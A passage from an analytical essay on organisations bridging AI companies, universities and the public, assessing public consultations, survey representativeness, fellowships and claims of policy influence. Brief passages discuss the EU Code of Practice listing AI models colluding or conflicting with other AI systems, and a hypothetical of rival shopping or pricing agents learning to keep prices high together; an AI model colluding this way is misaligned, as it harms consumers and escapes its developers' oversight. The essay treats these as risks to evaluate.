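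Checking the claims in a report also does not reveal what the model left out. One Heal Michigan participant could not find housing after leaving prison, although she had done everything she was supposed to. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there and spent years repairing it, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report quoted her story in its discussion of access to housing. Turan and McKenzie found that the model was better at identifying general themes than at choosing the details that make a problem vivid.

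Grouping carries a similar risk for minority views. The model may merge one person's unusual objection with a more common, similar-sounding claim, or leave it at the bottom of a long list. Turan and McKenzie add that companies train their models to avoid offensive language, which may lead a model to soften opinions that are unpopular or that most people consider immoral. A consultation on prisons or immigration will contain many such opinions, and an official who reads a softened version will underestimate how angry people are.

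Turan and McKenzie argue for trusting the model despite these problems. They say a Mina member who summarised other members' views might slant the summary towards the outcome he wanted, whereas a language model gains nothing from any outcome. They accept that the model isn't objective, and their argument doesn't cover the person who gives it instructions. They got the clearest reports by looking at a first draft and then telling the model to merge or rename certain topics. An official could do the same to hide a topic he disliked by having it merged into a larger one.

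The participants' review was useful, but the institute designed it and reported the results. Outside evaluators could give the same transcripts to the software and to several trained readers, then compare what each found and missed. They could also repeat the analysis with slightly different instructions to see whether the main topics stayed the same, and check whether errors disproportionately affected people who spoke in dialect or through a translator.

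Some of the institute's other plans would have relied on the model much more. It had built a feature that let users chat with a simulated voice for each group of opinions. Turan said the feature would "probably not" represent the community accurately. He wanted to keep it with other experimental code, separate from the main software, so that people who didn't trust it could still use the reports. His colleagues had also talked him out of using the phrase "in silico deliberation" in a post, because people might fear that machines would replace human debate. By June 2024 the institute had published the main software's code, but was still developing a chatbot that would interview participants and ask follow-up questions.

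### Alignment assemblies and committed audiences

The Collective Intelligence Project tried to give its consultations more influence by recruiting decision-makers before it consulted anyone. In 2023 and 2024 it ran its alignment assemblies with what it called "committed audiences", which included OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *Global Dialogues*, its page inviting partners to join a later survey, these audiences promised to take the public's views into account in their decisions. The work with Anthropic led to the Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

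This is a weak promise, since a company could keep it by reading the results and then doing what it had already planned. It is still better than no promise, because it gives the organisers someone to question afterwards. A company could make a stronger commitment by naming the decision in advance and agreeing to publish its reasons if it went against the public's answer.

### Who answers the Global Dialogues survey

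The project launched Global Dialogues in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research, recruits about 1,000 people for each round. They spend 15 minutes to an hour on Remesh, a website where a moderator sets the questions and participants write and vote on answers. The survey repeats some questions so researchers can track changes over time. AI companies, governments and other partners can also propose questions.

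The project describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested how close the survey comes to this. Evan Hadfield works for the project, which makes the unflattering results more credible. Their index compares the sample with the world's population:

index = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

Here p is a group's share of the sample, q is its share of the world's population, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose the world had three groups, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the people, and a sample had 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the index is 0.80. This means 20% of the sample would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the population.

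| How the index divides people | Average over seven rounds | Best possible with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | – |
| Continent | 0.83 | – |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The survey has the right balance of men and women and a fair balance of continents, but it is much less representative of smaller groups. The seventh round had 1,022 participants from 65 countries, an average of about 16 per country, which is far too few to show what people in any one country think.

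Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. But if three elderly Nigerian women represent millions, the result depends heavily on which three took part. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting by country, gender and age, a typical round is only as precise as a random sample of 189 people. By the usual formula, the margin of error on a result near 50% is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a random sample of 1,000. When they weighted for urban and rural homes, the equivalent sample fell to 96, because online surveys reach few rural people.

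Weighting cannot fix every gap in a survey sample. If a group has no participants, there are no responses to weight. People who join a paid online panel may also differ from their neighbours of the same age and sex, especially in how much they use AI. An online survey also cannot include the more than two billion people without internet access.

Global Dialogues is not unusually bad by these standards. The World Values Survey, a much older academic project, scored only about 0.20 by country, gender and age, because it covered fewer countries. But its rounds averaged about 57,600 people, so even after weighting they were as precise as a random sample of about 5,700. It provides more information about the countries it covers than Global Dialogues, which reaches more of the world but has fewer participants in each country.

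In its post *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the project announced that it had also joined a narrower consultation, the Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum, run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forum asked nationally representative samples from the United States and India how AI agents should behave. According to Stanford, the project was one of several organisations that checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

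### What people said about trusting AI

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which pools results from seven rounds, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Some 55% trusted chatbots, but about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Fifty-five percent thought AI would make good jobs harder to find, and 28% thought it would make them easier to find.

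The comparison with politicians is striking but easy to misread. A chatbot helps one user at a time and rarely has to refuse anyone for somebody else's benefit, whereas a politician has to choose between people who disagree. People can therefore trust a chatbot to answer a question without wanting it to govern. Only 37% of survey respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

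The project has not reported this result consistently. The Collective Intelligence Project's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gave the 58% figure for the question about better decisions, although only a minority had agreed. Another of its posts, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, said that in three rounds between March and August 2025 the public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions. Different rounds or wordings might explain some of the gap, but a politician who quoted the wrong version could claim that most of the world would rather have AI in charge.

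The reported number of participants also varies. The review gives over 10,000 people in six rounds, the pooled report gives more than 6,000 in seven, and Hadfield and Konya's figures for seven rounds add up to 7,522. The data are public, so anyone can recount the participants. Until the project reconciles its figures, Hadfield and Konya's are the safest to use because they give the number for each round.

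### How the answers reach companies and governments

According to the project's own review, Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the survey to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The review gives no example of a model or rule that changed as a result. Taiwan is also a less independent example than it seems, because Tang, who ran the ministry until 2024, has since represented the project at events.

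OpenAI's involvement is easier to see but less informative. The company hosted an event for the Global Dialogues Challenge, in which people used the survey data to make games, essays and tests for AI models. According to OpenAI, one of its researchers moderated the panel and another was a judge. Employees may take ideas from the evening's discussion back to work, but the event did not commit the company to anything.

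Even if a survey shows that most people want a chatbot to be fair, engineers still have to decide which answers count as fair. The project therefore built Weval, a website where experts and community groups can write test questions for AI models and describe what a good answer would include. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias. They produced 400 test questions and 107 criteria, and the project reported more than 70% agreement across the political groups.

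Such tests can also find faults that developers are unlikely to look for. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the project and local organisations asked AI models practical questions about voting. Most of the models gave generic or irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. Generic advice doesn't help a voter who needs to know which documents to bring to the polling station.

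In India, the project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Karya's workers wrote questions about health, farming, education and law, and judged answers to them. They produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 judgements. Anthropic has joined the project and Karya for further tests on law and farming. Because the workers judge actual answers, a developer can see which ones failed and try to fix them, which it could not do with a finding that people want AI to be trustworthy.

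## Evidence of influence on companies, universities and rules

A developer that learns which of its model's answers about farming or law have failed can fix them, ignore them, or fix them for reasons of its own. Whatever it does, the organisation that helped to find the failures may claim some credit. Bridging organisations make many such claims, about students, laboratories, rules and products. The evidence for them comes at four levels, which an invented workshop on price-setting AI agents can illustrate:

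1. Activity: 40 economists and engineers attend.
2. Participants' opinion: 30 of them say it was useful.
3. Adoption by others: a company adds a test proposed at the workshop to its own checks.
4. Changed outcomes: the company's agents collude less than they would have done without the workshop.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. People may enjoy a workshop without changing what they do afterwards, and a company may adopt a test that doesn't catch any problems.

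| Claim | Organisation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 16 PhD fellows chosen from 150 applicants | Cooperative AI Foundation | Activity |
| Three grants from about 350 applications | Cooperative AI Foundation | Activity |
| Published guidelines on AI and shared prosperity | Partnership on AI | Activity |
| 74% of summer-school attendees more motivated | Cooperative AI Foundation | Participants' opinion |
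| Retreat started new projects | Cooperative AI Foundation | Participants' opinion |
| Helped to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon | Cooperative AI Foundation | Adoption |
| Multi-agent risks in the EU Code of Practice | Cooperative AI Foundation | Adoption, cause uncertain |
| Report helped to inspire a $10 million funding call | Cooperative AI Foundation | Adoption, by its own partners |
| Public's principle used in a released model | Collective Intelligence Project | Adoption |

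None of these claims reaches the fourth level.

### Students and laboratories

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that its figures establish little about its impact. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) explained that the foundation's work usually takes years to have an effect, so the report deals mainly with activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter. In the foundation's 2024 accounts, the trustees wrote that they were mostly assessing whether it had carried out its plans well, and that they would have to assess long-term impact later.

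The PhD fellowship attracted 150 applicants in its first year. Assessors found 30% of the applications, about 45, relevant and of high quality, and the foundation offered places to 16 people. Eight, called scholars, received its full funding package, and the other eight, called affiliates, received only the programme's other benefits. The low acceptance rate shows that students wanted the money and contacts, but not whether the fellows will do research they would otherwise not have done. The same is true of the three grants made from about 350 applications.

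The summer school in Santa Cruz, California, had 46 attendees in 2024. If all of them answered the survey, about 34 said the school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most attendees had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, so they were already inclined towards such a career. The hosts also ran the survey themselves. The result is a good sign that the event went well, but motivation often fades. A better measure would be how many of the 46 were working in the field three years later.

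After a retreat for 38 senior researchers, a majority of those who answered the survey said it had led to new projects or collaborations. This is more useful than a claim about motivation because projects leave records that other people can check. If the foundation named the projects, a reader could look up who worked on them, whether any of the researchers came from companies, and whether they had written together before.

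The most concrete result at a university is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, led by Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 between 2021 and 2025 to help establish the lab, according to the foundation's grants list. It also gave £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford, which used the money to hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The foundation claims only that this helped the Oxford lab grow faster, which is believable because one extra researcher makes a large difference to a small new group. Foerster and Conitzer might well have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps later or for a different subject.

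Both laboratories now help to train new researchers. In *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), the foundation introduced 14 new fellows. Foerster supervises two of them, and Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, who received a grant in 2024, supervises a third. Applications rose to 240, which the foundation called a 35% increase on the first cohort. The accounts give 150 applications for that cohort, which would make the increase 60%.

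The foundation also supported a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, which ended in April 2026. According to *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026), it took 10 fellows, about 1% of applicants, and their mentors included researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. This is the mix of company and university researchers that bridging organisations promise. But AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, and several other bodies, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped fund or organise it. If a fellow later does important work, the foundation and all these organisations could claim credit for it.

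It is too early to judge the PhD fellows' careers, because the first fellows started in 2025 and most will need several more years to finish. Some publications have appeared, such as Tewolde's work on rules that sustain cooperation among AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation has mostly reported on its activities rather than their effects. *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reports more than 65 attendees and describes the talks, but does not repeat the question about motivation. The foundation's list of posts up to September 2026 contains one report on its overall impact, from March 2025.

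### Multi-agent risks in the EU Code of Practice

The foundation's boldest claim is about European rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from those models' advanced abilities. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

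During 2024 the foundation gave the drafters a shortened version of its then-unpublished multi-agent report and joined the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. Its trustees afterwards wrote that later versions of the Code included most of the foundation's additions on multi-agent risk.

The published texts are consistent with this. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains that the second draft included interactions with other AI models or systems among the sources of risk that developers must consider.

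The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), still includes interactions with other AI systems in its list of sources. Its list of "propensities", or tendencies a model may have, also includes "colluding" with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict are the three kinds of failure in the foundation's report, and they would be unlikely to appear together in the chapter if nobody involved had read that report or talked to its authors.

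Still, the match does not show who was responsible for the wording. Collusion, conflict and coordination are ordinary terms in economics, and other participants could have proposed them. The working group chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had sought compromises between comments from a wide range of stakeholders. The claim of "a majority" is even harder to check, because the accounts don't list or count the additions. The foundation could settle much of this by publishing its comments beside the first draft and marking what changed.

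The wording also has limited legal force, because multi-agent failure is not one of the four risks that every company following the chapter must assess. Those risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must also look for other systemic risks and, in doing so, examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

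Suppose a company is developing a model for use as a shopping agent. When it lists the risks, it must consider whether the model tends to collude with other agents. It might decide that widespread collusion would pose a risk to economic security, which the chapter gives as an example. It would then have to analyse that risk and decide whether it was acceptable. Or it might conclude that collusion over prices was a matter for competition law and go no further. The foundation's additions gave companies a reason to consider collusion, but largely let them decide whether to treat it as a risk.

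Companies can also comply with the Act without following the Code, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin only on 2 August 2026, so the wording has had little time to affect any product. The foundation doesn't seem to think the problem is solved, since it said in *New Memo* (September 2026) that current governance and risk management frameworks were not equipped to deal with the risks of multi-agent settings.

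The foundation probably influenced the text, and other people seem to have adopted its way of classifying the risks. This case would move up a level if a company tested for collusion because of the Code, found some, and changed its model before release.

### What companies have adopted

Google DeepMind helped launch the funding call of June 2026, but this seems to be only limited evidence that the company has taken up the Cooperative AI Foundation's ideas. The text of the call, in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), lists the foundation's multi-agent report among three papers that inspired it. The other two came from Google DeepMind and ARIA, so all three came from organisations issuing the call. Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), refers to the company's research from 2025 and does not name the foundation's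 report.

DeepMind has also influenced the foundation. DeepMind researchers wrote most of the 2020 agenda, and two of the foundation's trustees work at the company. One of them, Thore Graepel, joined the board in October 2025 after returning to DeepMind, where he leads a team on "post-AGI futures", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025). Google DeepMind was interested in cooperation between AI systems before the foundation existed, so its support for the subject in 2026 can't show that the foundation persuaded it.

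The foundation may have had more effect on how the partners will spend the money. The call includes a question about whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This is close to the foundation's long-standing test of whether someone would do the work anyway. For-profit companies may join projects but cannot lead them. A company acting alone would have less reason to set such conditions. The partners also will not fund lobbying or attempts to influence legislation, including campaigns for rules that might follow from the researchers' results. They planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026.

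The Partnership on AI aims to influence companies more directly, by writing recommendations for them. In its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity (2023), it recommends that companies look for signs that a system will help workers or harm them, for example by removing the central tasks of someone's job. It also recommends practices to reduce the harm. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the organisation said that its work with partners that year was "driving impact in practice, policy, and public understanding". This is its own assessment, and "practice" could mean anything from an endorsement to a redesigned product.

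To show that the guidelines had changed practice, the Partnership would need to name a company and a decision they affected. Suppose a firm planned to sell software that answers customers' calls. If it used the guidelines only after announcing the launch date, it would probably have changed little beyond its paperwork. If it found through the guidelines that the software would leave call-centre workers with only the angriest customers, and then changed the design or delayed the launch, the guidelines would have had an effect. A published assessment would let outsiders tell which had happened. Access Now complained when it left in 2020 that the Partnership had not changed its members' attitudes, but the guidelines did not exist then, so the complaint is not evidence of whether they worked.

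The Collective Intelligence Project has a clearer link to a widely used product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to their constitution, based on the Collective Constitutional AI research.

The change was still small. Anthropic chose one principle from the public's constitution to adopt and used the rest only in research. The experiment reduced bias by replacing the whole constitution, so it does not show the effect of any single principle. Anthropic could measure the effect of the one it adopted by training two versions of a model that differed only in that principle. The company also may not have needed the public's help, since its staff were already working to reduce bias and might have written a similar rule themselves.

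### Who writes with whom

Counting joint papers would measure contact between companies and universities without relying on anyone's opinion of a workshop. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Four of the five organisations, all but the Partnership on AI, were founded after almost all of that increase had happened. If joint papers keep becoming more common, some of the people at any workshop will write together afterwards because of the wider trend rather than the workshop.

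Such counts also do not show whether companies and universities study the same things. In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared research from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with research from six American universities. They used 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined.

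An outside body could help fill this gap, since a company knows the most about how people use its products and may have the least reason to publish what it knows. But the study covers only published papers, so a company that studies its chatbot's effects on users without publishing the results would look the same as one that doesn't study them.

### The direct route

Companies have also set up their own research bodies, which can bring in academics without an intermediary. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes the Anthropic Institute as Anthropic's research division. In June 2026 the institute released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors. No outside organisation could have collected those data without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic has also offered grants to economists since 2025, alongside the programmes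 at Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

The essay by Weyl and colleagues is an example of direct collaboration. E. Glen Weyl and Chris White lead research groups at Microsoft, and James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago and a researcher at Google. They argue that alignment has a neglected other side, "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, skills and rules so that society can use AI safely and share its benefits. The five bridging organisations claim a similar subject as their own, but these three people with company posts didn't need any of them to make an introduction. The essay was not entirely separate from the bridging organisations, because Weyl also founded RadicalxChange, the non-profit that received a grant on behalf of the Collective Intelligence Project, and a coalition of 23 people from different sectors contributed to the essay.

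Weyl and colleagues also suggest secondments, in which people work temporarily in another sector. A technologist might move to a ministry, a civil servant to a research laboratory, or a public-interest campaigner to a technology company. The United States has exchanged experts between government and research institutions for decades. A professor who spends a year inside an AI company will probably learn more about how it trains models than she would at a dozen workshops, and her secondment doesn't require a permanent organisation to run it.

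The direct route works less well when a problem involves more than one company. If agents from two rival developers learn to keep prices high together, each developer sees only its own agent's side. Neither will want to share its records with the other, and competition law may discourage them from discussing prices. An organisation independent of both could run the two agents in the same simulated market. It could also publish the result even if it embarrassed both companies, whereas a company's own institute needs the company's consent.

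Weyl and colleagues give another reason to value an intermediary, although they don't argue for one in particular. They discuss the "smart cities" projects of the 2010s, in which officials, engineers and planners tried to improve city life with digital systems and mostly struggled. In their view, experts from different fields who work together often discover that they disagree about what problem they are solving and what would count as evidence. Sorting that out is slow work that earns little credit in a company or a university. A small non-profit can pay people to do it, and can continue after a company reorganises its research team, provided that the non-profit's donors stay interested.

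An outside organisation adds least when one company wants to work with one professor on a question that suits them both. The Anthropic Institute can arrange that faster and with better data. The case for an outside organisation is stronger when the work needs rival companies to take part, or when the answer may be unwelcome to all of them, but companies have least reason to join such projects.

### The counterfactual problem

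To know what a programme changed, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second scenario, which is called the counterfactual. For example, two researchers who meet at a retreat and write a paper together may already have read each other's work, attended the same conferences and shared a former student. They might have written the same paper six months later without the retreat.

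The problem is severe for the Cooperative AI Foundation because it works in a small field. Of the 11 named speakers at its 2025 summer school, five had received its grants, two were on its staff, and one was a trustee. The list would look much the same whether the foundation built much of the field or found the people who already led it and paid them to continue.

Asking participants does not solve the problem. They don't know what they would have done otherwise, and gratitude may affect their answers, especially if they hope for another grant. A better approach is to follow the people who almost got in. In the fellowship's first year, if all 16 fellows came from the 45 or so good applicants, about 29 good applicants missed out. Suppose that five years later an evaluator counted how many in each group had written a paper with someone at an AI company, and found these invented results:

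| Group | People | Wrote with a company researcher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Good applicants turned down | 29 | 10 | 34% |

Eight of the foundation's 16 fellows wrote jointly with a company researcher. If the fellows had done so only as often as the applicants the foundation turned down, the number would have been five or six. The fellowship would then account for two or three of the eight.

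Even that estimate would be unreliable. With groups this small, the margin of error on the 16-point difference is about 30 points, so the true effect could be large, zero or negative. Halving the margin would take about four cohorts of the same size. The foundation also chose the fellows because it thought they were better than the others, and better researchers would probably have found company partners more easily without help.

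The usual way to deal with this second difficulty is to compare only people close to the cut-off, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the assessors ranked every applicant, the people in 16th and 17th place were probably almost equally good, but only one received a fellowship. The method assumes that applicants near the cut-off are alike in everything except the decision, which is not true if the assessors bend the rules to move a favourite above the cut-off.

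The fellowship has two such lines. The affiliates were probably ranked below the scholars, so comparing the lowest-ranked affiliates with the best applicants turned down would test the value of events, contacts and advice, which bridging organisations claim to be good at providing. Comparing the highest-ranked affiliates with the lowest-ranked scholars would test the value of the money. But with eight people on each side of a line, the margin of error would be close to 50 percentage points, so the foundation would have to combine applicants from many years or join with other funders.

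The UK government's Alignment Project could learn more from a single round. It shortlisted 101 projects and funded 60, so it could compare those with the 41 it rejected, which its own staff had considered strong. The margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect. The rejected researchers may also have found money elsewhere, perhaps from one of the same donors. The comparison would then show what this particular grant added, which could be little even if funding in general mattered a great deal.

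Studies of other funders suggest that the effect of a grant on a researcher's later career is hard to predict. In a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands, Thijs Bol and colleagues found that those just above the cut-off for a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, despite nearly identical review scores. A bridging organisation that treated later grants as a sign of talent would therefore be partly measuring the effect of its own selection. In 2019 Yang Wang and colleagues found that young American scientists who narrowly missed a major health research grant but stayed in the profession later produced more highly cited work than those who narrowly won.

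Instead of ranking applicants it considers equally good, a funder could draw lots among them. The British Academy has tried this with some of its small research grants. The method would suit the Cape Town fellowship, which had about 100 applicants for every place, because its organisers must have had trouble telling the tenth-best applicant from the twentieth. Rejected applicants might also accept losing a draw more easily than being told their work was not good enough.

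None of this would cost much. Publications and employers are mostly public, so an evaluator could track rejected applicants without surveying them. The foundation would need to keep its assessors' scores, tell applicants how it planned to use them, and decide what would count as success before it knew how the fellows had fared, since a funder that chooses its measures afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the results look good.
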